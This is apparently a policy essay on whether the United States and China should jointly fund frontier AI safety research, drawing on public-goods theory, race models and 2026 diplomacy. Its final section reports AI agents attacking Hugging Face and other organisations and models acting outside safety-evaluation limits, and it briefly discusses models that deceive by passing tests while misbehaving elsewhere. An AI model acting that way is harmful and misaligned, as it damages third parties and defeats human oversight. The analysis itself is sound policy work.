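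A reviewer of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* cautioned that even when a country would gain by paying alone, its leaders would still rather pass the cost to another country that could afford it. The reviewer added that few global problems require every country's help. The world can slow climate change without Monaco or Montenegro. Managing frontier AI probably doesn't require every country either, because only a handful have the leading developers, but China and the United States are both among them.

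### Which kind of good is safety research?

A published method is close to a best-shot good. Suppose two teams are looking for a reliable way to detect when a model is lying. Once one team publishes such a method, everyone can use it, and the other team's weaker method adds little. If only the larger programme counted in the example, separate American and Chinese programmes of $5.42 billion and $4.61 billion would cost $10.03 billion in total and achieve no more than the American one alone.

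Funding a second team is less wasteful than it may seem, because nobody knows beforehand which team will succeed. A second team with different ideas improves the odds, and it can also find mistakes in the first team's work. But the second team doesn't have to be Chinese. The United States could fund two competing teams at home, or it could fund one and Britain the other.

Other safety work is cumulative. Every new test may cover a danger that earlier ones missed, and every incident report adds to what researchers know about how systems fail. Castro wants the two countries to cooperate on testing, incident reports and ways of containing a dangerous model, partly because both already pay for such work at home and sometimes duplicate it. If they divided the topics, each could cover more with the same budget. They could do this without a common fund, although each would need to know roughly what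 the other was doing.

The use of safety methods is closer to a weakest-link good. If nine developers adopt a good method and the tenth releases a dangerous model, the public is still exposed to that model. In a pure weakest-link case, the whole world's safety would depend on the less careful country. China would then be willing to spend up to $4.61 billion on making its own systems safe, as long as the United States matched it. The United States would be willing to spend up to $5.42 billion, but spending more than China would add no safety, so both would stop at $4.61 billion.

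In that case neither country can free ride, and both have to pay. But each would be paying to make its own systems safe rather than paying into a joint project. And with a weakest-link good, a country that expects the other to do nothing will do nothing too. Varian suggests that one side can easily solve this by going first. Its effort would give the other a reason to match it, so the United States might achieve more by acting than by waiting for an agreement.

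Real safety work lies between these extremes. A careless developer can do more damage if its systems are very capable, and a careful one may be able to detect or repair some of the damage that others cause. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) studies such mixed cases, in which small contributions affect the outcome more than large ones but do not determine it alone. It finds that states can sometimes design arrangements that each has an interest in keeping and that leave all of them better off than if they acted separately.

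### Does the size of the bill require two payers?

In the example, a $5 billion safety laboratory would lower the expected loss by $27.5 billion for the United States and $18.4 billion for China, so either country would come out well ahead even if it paid for the whole thing. The simplest argument for co-financing, that the research costs too much for one country, therefore doesn't hold in this case.

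Some economists think the United States should be willing to pay far more than that. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that American policymakers put on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per person. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk would be worthwhile, even if the welfare of future generations were given no weight. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion.

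Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner acting for all of society would give up at least 10 percent of consumption each year, even if the chance of disaster were as low as 1 percent. These figures estimate what people ought to be willing to pay, whereas the same paper puts actual spending on AI safety at close to zero percent of world GDP. If its estimates or Jones's are even roughly right, spending a few billion dollars on AI safety would be worthwhile for either government acting alone.

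The example optimistically assumes that spending $5.42 billion removes 93 percent of the risk. The research might work much less well. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. In the paper's main case, this lowers an assumed 25 percent chance of catastrophe to 14 percent, and an assumed 75 percent chance to 51 percent. Gan presents these risks as scenarios, not estimates.

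If money worked only a fifth as well in the example, so that k was $10 billion, the United States would want to spend $11.0 billion and China $6.9 billion. The bill would be about twice as large, but the United States would still pay it alone.

The argument about size holds for some all-or-nothing projects. Suppose a project would remove the entire risk, but only if it were fully funded. The United States would pay up to $30 billion for it and China up to $20 billion, so a project costing between $30 billion and $50 billion would need both governments. The joint frontier laboratory, at about $35 billion, falls within that range, but safety is only part of its purpose, and it is hard to believe that any laboratory could remove the whole risk. The cost of the $1 billion and $5 billion safety laboratories is not a good reason to insist that both governments pay.

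### Would free riding stop the work?

The example doesn't support the simplest form of a second argument, that each government will wait for the other and the research will never begin. China can free ride only if the United States pays, and the United States does pay because it has so much to lose. Blomquist and colleagues use Olson's term "privileged group" for states with enough money and enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do.

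Free riding still does some harm. It leaves total spending about $1 billion lower than it should be, and the remaining risk at 1 in 15,000 instead of 1 in 25,000. Free riding may also seem unfair to American voters, which matters if Congress has to approve the money.

The bigger danger is delay. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over five years and the research would work as soon as somebody paid for it. Each year without research would then cost the United States $5 billion to $6 billion in expected losses. Holding out for an equal split could save it only $3 billion, so waiting much more than six months would cost more than it could save. China has less to lose, so it could wait eight to nine months, hoping the United States would pay for everything, before its expected losses exceeded its possible savings.

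Olson and Zeckhauser noticed the same imbalance in alliances. The larger ally loses more by withholding its contribution, and it has less to gain from bargaining because the smaller ally has less to offer. They also saw that a threat to leave an ally unprotected often fails because the common enemy would grow stronger if the ally fell.

The United States might also threaten to pay for the research itself and withhold the results from China unless China contributed. Economists would call such research a "club good", because one more user takes nothing from the others and the owner can still exclude outsiders. But withholding a safety method from Chinese developers would leave the United States exposed to less safe Chinese systems. The threat would be more believable for methods that also made AI more powerful, because the United States would have another reason to withhold them.

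The fear of free riding is therefore a reason to look for an arrangement in which one side's money depends on the other's, but it doesn't justify the United States doing nothing until there is one.

### Trust in the results

A third argument is that Chinese officials will not trust research that only Americans have paid for. They might suspect a safety tool contains a hidden way into Chinese computers, or that a recommended method would slow Chinese companies down. They might also think American researchers had tested for dangers that worry the US government but ignored China's concerns.

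Such suspicions are reasonable, but paying for the research does little by itself to remove them. Chinese scientists can test the method on Chinese models if the published work includes the code, the data and enough detail to repeat the experiments. Checking an experiment usually costs much less than inventing the method. Castro makes a similar point about joint exercises in which researchers probe models for ways to misuse them. He thinks technical skill and coordination would be enough, without political trust.

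A government that pays for research can help choose the topics, place its scientists on the teams, and learn about failed experiments, all of which are harder to do if it only reads the published papers. This could matter a great deal for research on deception, because a model might pass a published test but behave badly elsewhere, and the people who designed the test would know its weaknesses best.

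China could have much of this without contributing half the money. The United States might offer places to Chinese scientists because it wants their government to believe the results. Those places would be less secure if China paid nothing, since whoever pays for a laboratory can usually decide who works there. The need for trust is therefore a reason for joint work, and perhaps for a modest Chinese contribution in return for a guaranteed role, but it doesn't require China to pay half of a multi-billion-dollar bill.

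A government might contribute mainly to find out what its rival knows, so payment isn't proof of good faith either. American officials would probably suspect China of this even if it weren't true.

### Would Chinese developers use the research?

The best argument for involving China is that more developers might use the results. Ho and colleagues thought international research could be worthwhile if it produced results faster or led more developers to use them. The second benefit matters more here, because the United States can already fund faster progress on its own.

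Suppose half the risk comes from American systems and half from Chinese ones, and that China ignores everything the United States learns. American research can then reduce only half the risk. The United States would spend $4.03 billion to cut its expected loss from American systems to $2 billion, but would still face an expected loss of $15 billion from Chinese systems. Its total cost would be about $21.0 billion, compared with $7.42 billion if China used the results.

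Whether China pays and whether it uses the research are separate matters, as the American costs show:

| | The US pays alone | The two governments split $6.44 billion equally |
|---|---|---|
| China ignores the results | $21.0 billion | $18.8 billion |
| China uses the results | $7.4 billion | $4.4 billion |

If the United States pays for the research alone, China's adoption of the results is worth $13.6 billion to the United States. An equal Chinese payment is worth $3.0 billion to the United States if China uses the results and $2.2 billion if it doesn't. The United States would therefore be much better off if China used the research and paid nothing than if China paid half and didn't use it.

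Pressing China for money could even be a mistake for the United States. Suppose China would certainly use the results if the United States paid for everything, but might walk away and ignore them if the United States demanded that it pay half. If the chance of China walking away were above about 18 percent, the United States would do better to pay the whole bill itself.

On the other hand, contributing might make China more likely to use the research. Officials who had defended the project in budget meetings would want it to succeed, and Chinese scientists would bring its methods home. This is plausible, but even if China contributed, its companies would accept a method that made their products slower or more expensive only if the government required it or they wanted it for their own purposes.

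China also has a reason to use the research for free. Its own expected loss would be $11.3 billion if it ignored the American results and did nothing else, but $1.33 billion if it used them. If the Chinese government believed these estimates, it would expect to save about $10 billion by using the research. It would be more likely to refuse if it distrusted the research, thought the risk was small, or feared that its companies would fall behind.

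Even a distrustful China might fund its own research to make its systems safe. In the example, it would spend $3.22 billion on methods for Chinese systems. If that research worked as well as American research, the cost to the United States would fall from $21.0 billion to about $9.0 billion. This outcome is much less frightening than the one where China does nothing, but the two countries together would still be some $7 billion worse off than under a shared project, mostly because neither would benefit from the other's discoveries.

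China could take part in the research without helping to pay for it. Chinese scientists could help choose topics, repeat experiments and adapt methods to Chinese models while the United States paid for the laboratory. If China paid their salaries, however, that could also count as co-financing, and their contribution might be worth far more to the project than an equal sum in cash.

Governments can also adopt safety rules they didn't help pay for. Ho and colleagues give the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Many states follow its standards without being full members, because they think it is in their interest. Ho and colleagues also suggest that countries could restrict imports of AI from places that lack international certification, much as they bar aircraft from places that don't meet aviation standards. That would give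 Chinese companies with foreign customers a reason to adopt safety methods, regardless of who paid for the research.

### If one government thinks the risk is much smaller

The example assumes that both governments put the risk at 0.1 percent. If both put it at 0.01 percent, the United States would want to spend only $0.81 billion. China would want to spend nothing, because even the first dollar of research would save it no more than a dollar. Together they would still want to spend $1.83 billion, enough for the smaller laboratory but not the larger one.

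At 0.005 percent, neither government would pay anything alone, but together they would find it worth spending about $0.45 billion. In this narrow range, the work would happen only if both contributed, and the project would be small.

Each tenfold increase in the risk adds only $4.61 billion to what each country wants to spend. At the 25 percent risk in one of Gan's scenarios, the United States would want to spend about $16.5 billion and would have even less reason to wait for China, assuming the money still worked as well as in the example.

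An equal split is harder to reach when the two governments disagree about the risk. If the United States puts the risk at 0.1 percent and China puts it at 0.01 percent, China would rather have no project than pay half, so an American refusal to pay alone would not change its mind. China's half would be $3.22 billion, more than the $2 billion it would expect to lose without any research.

If the beliefs were reversed, China would want $4.61 billion of research and the United States only $0.81 billion, so China would pay for all of it. The more worried government pays, even if it has less to lose. This gives both governments a reason to sound calmer in public than they are, so their statements are an unreliable guide to what they would be willing to spend.

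## How strategic competition changes the calculation

In the worked example, each government counts only its own costs, and a Chinese gain does the United States no harm. Military rivals rarely see things that way. American officials might accept that a joint project would save their country money and still reject it because China would gain more. They would be judging the deal by relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with its rival.

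### Does it matter who gains more?

Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argued that such refusals are reasonable. No world government protects states from one another, so a partner that gains more today may use the difference against you later. He wrote the value of a deal to a state as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state minds a gap. If a deal is worth 10 to the United States and 16 to China, the United States accepts it when k is 1, because U is 4. When k is 2, U is −2, and the United States refuses a deal that would have made it better off.

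Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) replied that this worry is serious mainly when there are only two states, because anything that helps a state's partner then helps its only rival. When there are many states, two that cooperate both pull ahead of the rest, and a state that refuses risks falling behind those that don't. Frontier AI is close to the two-state case, since American officials worry about one rival far more than any other.

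Robert Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, modelled why states worry about a rival gaining more from cooperation. States in his model care only about their own welfare, but one may be able to use an advantage to attack the other successfully. Cooperation breaks down if the expected losses from fighting are low enough to make war a real option. If those losses are too high, a rival's larger gain is no threat, and the same two states can cooperate. Nuclear weapons would make war between the United States and China extremely destructive, which favours cooperation. AI could weaken that protection, for instance if it helped one side find the other's nuclear forces.

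In the worked example, moving from a project that the United States pays for alone to an equal split saves the United States $3.0 billion and costs China $2.7 billion. Under Grieco's formula, caring about relative gains in dollars would make the split even more attractive to the United States and even less attractive to China. So American reluctance has to come from something the dollar figures leave out, such as the risk that China's AI systems or armed forces would grow stronger. By Powell's reasoning, a shared frontier laboratory should cause a lot of alarm, but a method for catching a deceptive model should cause little, because it is hard to attack anyone with it.

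### Putting a price on China's involvement

One way to include the worry is to add a strategic cost, S, to the American cost of an equal split. The split then costs the United States $4.42 billion plus S, compared with $7.42 billion for paying alone, so the United States prefers the split only if S is below $3.0 billion.

That limit assumes China would use American-funded results anyway. If they would go unused in China, paying alone would cost the United States $21.0 billion, and the limit would rise to about $16.6 billion. For cases in between, with q as the chance that China would ignore research it had no part in,

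limit on S = $3.0 billion + q × $13.6 billion

At even odds the limit is $9.8 billion. (All of this assumes that China would use the results of a project it had helped to pay for.)

These limits are small by the standards of great-power rivalry. Suppose Americans valued their lead in AI at $3 trillion, about a tenth of annual US output. Joint work that raised the chance of losing the lead by 0.1 percentage points would have a strategic cost of $3 billion, and a rise of just over half a percentage point would reach the higher limit. Nobody can measure such small changes in risk, so two sensible officials could disagree about whether the same project was worth it.

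Joint research could hurt the United States in several ways. Chinese researchers might pick up training methods along with safety methods. They would learn which American approaches had failed and which American scientists were worth recruiting. China's intelligence services would have a new target within easy reach. Safer models might also let China put AI into its armed forces sooner. Washington might have to make a concession to start the project, perhaps by relaxing some of its chip controls.

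S includes only the loss that working together adds. If the United States would otherwise pay for the research alone and publish everything, what China learns from the papers doesn't count, because China would learn it anyway. Americans would also learn about Chinese systems from a joint project, which would lower S and might make it negative.

China faces a similar calculation. It would prefer an equal split to paying for everything itself only if its own strategic cost stayed below $2.6 billion. Chinese officials could easily put that cost higher if they thought the laboratory was a way for Americans to inspect Chinese companies.

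### Racing to be first

Treating the strategic cost as fixed ignores how each side's behaviour changes the other's. Economists and political scientists have tried to capture this with models of a race. An early paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At full enmity, e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

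Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to s − Δ, so winning is worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to cut corners if these are equal, which happens when

s = Δ/e

The leader takes just enough risk to keep its rival from trying to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70 percent of the time. If enmity is only 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk of disaster falls to 40 percent. A leader can be completely safe if its lead is at least as large as the level of enmity.

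The average risk also depends on what the teams know. These figures follow from the paper's formulas for two teams with μ = 1:

| What the teams know | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Less enmity lowers the risk in every row. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging rivals into joint projects. Merging would also leave fewer teams. With five teams at full enmity, the risk in the first row rises from 50 to 80 percent.

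A joint project would also show each side how capable the other is. That can raise the risk, because a team that finds its rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. If μ is 2, so that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less, the risk at full enmity is 33 percent when teams know only their own capability and 42 percent when they also know their rival's.

The model is very simple. There is one race, the winner takes nearly everything, and a team can get safety only by going slower. The model doesn't include research that would make a given level of capability safer, which is what a joint AI safety project would pay for.

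### When safer technology is used sooner

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) does include growing knowledge. Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each starts with limited knowledge and has some chance of learning more in every period, up to a third level, where it can use the technology safely. Before then, it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it has reached the second level, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives a state the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of disaster. Winning is worth 0, losing −e, and a disaster −1 to both states, with e below 1, so each would rather lose than have a disaster.

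If researchers make the most powerful version safer and the two states behave as before, the danger falls. But a state that was holding back may decide the version is now safe enough to use, and its rival may then feel it has to do the same. This is risk compensation, in which people take more risk because each risky act has become less dangerous.

In one of the draft's examples, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state is ahead. When the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can hold back, and they use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Below about 17 percent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. An advance that cut the danger from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make the world less safe. Further advances would help, because the states would already be taking the biggest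 risks open to them.

In their draft, Stafford and colleagues find that this is less of a problem between bitter rivals, since they deploy dangerous technology anyway and any improvement makes them safer. It is more of a problem between two states that are cautious enough to wait but could be tempted to deploy by a small safety advance. In that case, Stafford and colleagues suggest, scientists might hold back small advances until they had a large one to share, or work on making a less powerful version safe enough to use instead of the dangerous one.

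If risk compensation in the worked example cancelled half of every reduction in risk through faster deployment, the United States acting alone would spend $4.03 billion and face a total cost of $21.0 billion. That is far more than the $7.42 billion it would face without risk compensation, but still less than the cost of doing nothing. The saving from an equal split and the limit on S would both fall from $3.0 billion to $2.3 billion. The first dollar of American research would be wasted only if risk compensation cancelled more than 93 percent of the benefit.

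There is little evidence on how strong the effect would be in practice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found no significant difference in unsafe choices between laboratory races with a maximum risk of 0.6 and those with a maximum of 0.9, but participants who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. The participants were people playing a short game, not governments, but the result suggests that falling behind may matter more to racers than the exact level of risk.

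### Why faster safety research can also slow a race

A newer model supports the opposite conclusion. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can speed up or slow down AI development at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable company's AI capabilities don't exceed safety knowledge. If they do, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

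Whether the companies race depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes once they are past the safe limit. In the simplest case the hazard is constant, and there are two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)
upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

Here α is how fast a company's progress raises its profits, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. Below the lower cutoff, the companies can't sustain a safe pace, because each does better by racing. Between the cutoffs, both racing and restraint are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. Above the upper cutoff, only restraint is stable.

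With α = 2, β = 1 and a hazard of 0.45, companies race if safety advances at half their top speed, because the hazard is below the lower cutoff of 0.5. If safety advances at 0.8 of top speed, the hazard is above the upper cutoff of 0.4, and restraint is the stable outcome. When safety research is faster, companies give up little growth by staying within the safe limit.

The two papers reach different conclusions because they model different kinds of progress. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, research makes a reckless act somewhat less dangerous, while in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it raises the level of AI that companies can build with no danger. A patch that stops most failures of a risky AI system is the first kind of progress. Reliable evidence that a system is safe to release would be closer to the second, and it looks like the better use of joint money.

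Other recent models are less informative about this choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a two-player model and compares it to the race between the United States and China. It takes the speed of safety learning as given and leaves investment in that learning to later work. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose between pausing and racing, where a state that races faces a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the governments fear losing control of AI enough, pausing is in each one's own interest. If they fear it less, the outcome depends heavily on how far apart they are.

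### How far ahead is the United States?

Published estimates mostly put the American lead at several months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In December 2025 the British AI Security Institute put the gap between the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and the best closed models at four to eight months. This is an indirect measure of the American lead, because most leading Chinese models were open-weight and the leading American ones were closed.

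The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from DeepSeek in September 2025. The best American model it tried solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The center isn't neutral, since it is part of a government competing with China, but its result matches the other two estimates of which country was ahead. All three estimates are about a year old, and none covers models that companies haven't released.

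A lead in months also doesn't show how long China would need to catch up if the United States stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates this for a follower six months behind the leader, a gap assumed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If the follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, it slows down as it runs out of things to copy and needs 12 months to catch up. A follower that kept pace through its own research would need only 6.0 months, and one with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4. The catch-up time therefore depends heavily on how much of China's progress is its own, which outsiders can't easily tell.

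The models make different predictions for narrow and wide leads:

| Model | Narrow lead | Wide lead |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The leader cuts safety to stay ahead | The leader can afford to be safe |
| Stafford and colleagues | If enmity is high, a laggard that can still win takes big risks; drawing level makes it more careful | The laggard has little chance and waits, so the risk is often lowest |
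| Roussel and colleagues | Both race, unless they greatly fear losing control | The leader may pause while the laggard races |
| Gan | Less time to respond to cheating, so a pause is harder to agree on | More time to respond |

In three of the four models, a wide lead is safer in at least one respect. In the second model, the worst position may be an intermediate lead, where a bitter rival is behind but close enough to gamble. A lead of about seven months could well be in that range, though none of these models is precise enough to confirm this.

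The same reasoning applies to what a joint project shares. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies that narrow the gap between rivals can lead them to cut corners on safety when making AI safer greatly reduces its performance, which the paper considers the more likely case. Giving China a large stock of advanced chips might have that effect, but sharing only tests for dangerous behaviour probably wouldn't.

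Gan's formula for catch-up time gives a rough estimate of how much capability leakage would help the follower. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10 percent increase in the rate at which ideas spread from leader to follower would shorten the catch-up time by about 0.6 months. A careful safety project might increase that rate by much less than 10 percent, because so much already spreads through papers, products and people changing jobs.

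### Paying alone and keeping the lead

Some Americans conclude that their country should fund safety research itself and stay as far ahead as possible. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a healthy lead would let the United States use some of it to work on safety when the danger was greatest, but that with China close behind there would be no time to slow down. On this view, a joint project would give up the lead that makes caution possible.

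Gan's scenario gives this some support. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader alone stops improving its models for 12 months and uses the time for safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent, compared with 27 percent if both pause for 12 months. These figures come from a deliberately grim scenario, in which unrestrained development by a single leader already carries a 75 percent risk. But they show why a leader might not think it needs its rival's agreement.

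The leader can't pause for longer than 12 months without being overtaken. If both countries pause, they can go on for longer, and after 24 months the chance of catastrophe falls to 7 percent. All of these figures also assume that the first country to reach the most advanced AI in the model ends the danger from the other country's systems, perhaps by finding a way to defend against them. Without that assumption, even the 24-month joint pause leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, because the follower goes on to build the same dangerous systems with weaker safety methods. The case for relying on a lead therefore depends on how much the winner could do about everyone else's AI, because a winner that could do little would need its rival to be careful too.

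*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that cooperation would reduce both the shared dangers of a race and the chance that the rival gains a decisive advantage, so even a government that cares mostly about its own position has reason to prefer cooperation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts, judging by China's public behaviour, that China is racing towards superintelligence, but warns that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that there is one.

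Neither reply shows that China has to pay, because the United States could pay for the research alone and publish the safety methods. It would keep most of its lead if it didn't share its most capable models.

Joint research could be worth more as part of a larger agreement that includes a pause. In Gan's example, countries can sustain a pause through month 18.9. If they also commit to equal amounts of safety research and can verify it, they can sustain the pause through month 25.5, because they gain more from keeping the agreement and are less tempted to break it. Each country could pay for its own share of the research, so the longer pause doesn't depend on a common fund.

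The leader could also contribute its knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards for being first are high, it works only if the gap between leader and laggard falls within certain sizes. China would then contribute restraint, which might be worth more to the United States than the $3 billion it would save under an equal split.

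## What Washington, Beijing and the AI companies say they want

Both governments would have to want a deal in which China gave up some speed in AI development in return for American knowledge. In 2026 both mostly talked about other things. American officials wanted to keep their country's lead, and Chinese officials wanted the United States to stop restricting their access to technology. The leading American AI companies wanted more time to make their systems safe, but not if it let China catch up. Public statements by the governments and these companies include few, if any, requests for the two countries to fund research together.

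### Washington wants to negotiate from in front

Bessent, the treasury secretary, leads US relations with China. On the sidelines of the Beijing summit in May, he told CNBC that the two countries would draw up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". According to the news site Domino Theory, he doubted that the two countries would be "having the same discussions" if China had been as far ahead as the United States was.

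A lead may help, as Bessent says, but it isn't enough. The United States was also ahead in May 2024, when the Geneva talks achieved very little. If American officials believe, as Bessent does, that their lead keeps China talking, they will refuse to pay for any project that might shrink that lead, such as a shared frontier laboratory. They might still agree to a fund for published safety research.

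Trump put it more bluntly on social media in September: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His domestic policy is less hands-off than that sounds. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, which quotes the post, points out that his administration reviews new models before release, under a scheme that is "voluntary" mainly in name.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence, VOA reported. According to Interfax-Ukraine's longer account, he called the technology almost completely good, but with some "bad elements" that people would have to manage very carefully. Yet Fox News reported at about the same time that Trump had said he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

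The two statements are consistent if Trump objects to rules from international bodies but not to rules he agrees with Xi himself. A research fund wouldn't regulate anyone, so his objection doesn't strictly apply to it. A project with two members would also look less "globalist" than one under the United Nations.

Members of Congress criticise the administration for different but compatible reasons. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and to start before 2027. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep advanced chips from China, as Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* reported. A Democratic Congress might therefore spend more on AI safety and still refuse to share that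 money or advanced chips with China.

### Beijing wants respect, and fewer restrictions

Chinese officials describe AI safety as keeping the technology under human control, which Xi called for in both Washington and Shenzhen. Their accounts of the talks contain little detail. A Xinhua report on the September consultations, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". It's hard to tell from this wording what China would do, let alone what it would pay for.

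Officials have been clearer about what they dislike than about what they want. In September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called his remarks a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). But China was objecting to a slowdown on American terms more than to talks. The next day Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing.

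Scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which had held 14 rounds of the unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution by June, are more specific. Xiao (2026), the centre's deputy director, warns in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that as AI systems become more autonomous, a government may mistake a malfunction for an attack. Xiao wants more expert talks, better channels for reporting incidents, joint discussion of safety testing, and steps to build confidence over military AI and cyber operations. The two governments could do all of this on their existing budgets.

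Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the same centre, does propose joint projects. In his chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he suggests that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" instead of technological competitors. The shared risks he lists include loss of control over advanced AI and the difficulty of understanding how large models work. But the pilot projects he recommends are in climate monitoring, disaster management, disease forecasting and similar fields, where they would serve the public without making AI itself safer. The two countries might agree more easily to fund these projects first, if Chinese officials share Sun's interest in them.

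### Which risks does Beijing believe in?

A government is unlikely to pay much to reduce a risk it doesn't believe in. Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI* that Americans too often assume China shares their fears. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned in 2015 that AI could end humanity, but neither China's political leaders nor the founders of its AI companies give such warnings. American companies are trying to use AI to build better AI, and expect progress to accelerate sharply when this works. Chinese companies are trying too, but because they have less computing power, they believe this acceleration is far off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree.

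According to Chan, Beijing worries more about social and political trouble. Its officials fear deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and users who become psychologically dependent on AI. They also fear social instability or a mass movement strong enough to bring down the Communist Party. Chinese rules fit this account. Besides requiring models to be registered and tested, they set extensive labelling requirements for AI-generated content and limit humanlike chatbots.

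If Chan is right, a joint project's research agenda could be contentious. Chinese developers must make their models avoid forbidden subjects, so a method that stops a model from deceiving its operators might also make it censor more reliably. American legislators could well object to paying for such a method, even if it also made Chinese systems less dangerous to Americans.

### How the incidents of 2026 changed the stakes

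Both governments gained more concrete reasons to worry in 2026, when new models became very good at finding security flaws and AI agents attacked outside organisations without being instructed to.

Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was much better at cyberattacks than earlier models. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that by May, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found software weaknesses that experts had missed for decades. Bessent warned that criminals or others could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale. In China, the head of the main security agency issued a rare warning that adversaries could use AI against critical infrastructure, and pointed to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

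The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. According to the German Marshall Fund, the agents also hacked OpenAI, and Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organisations. Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of safety evaluations, so the problem affected several companies across both countries.

Amodei called for a slowdown partly because of the Hugging Face attack and partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development so quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's guess, but a finance ministry might find such a loss easier to plan for than the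 end of civilisation. A 10 percent chance of losing $300 billion has the same expected cost, $30 billion, as the 0.1 percent chance of a $30 trillion catastrophe in the worked example.

Chan himself reports signs that Chinese views are shifting. State media covered the Hugging Face attack widely. Xi mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in July, and a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, later warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited the American incidents. Singer gives further evidence against a simple contrast between the two countries. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to Anthropic's.

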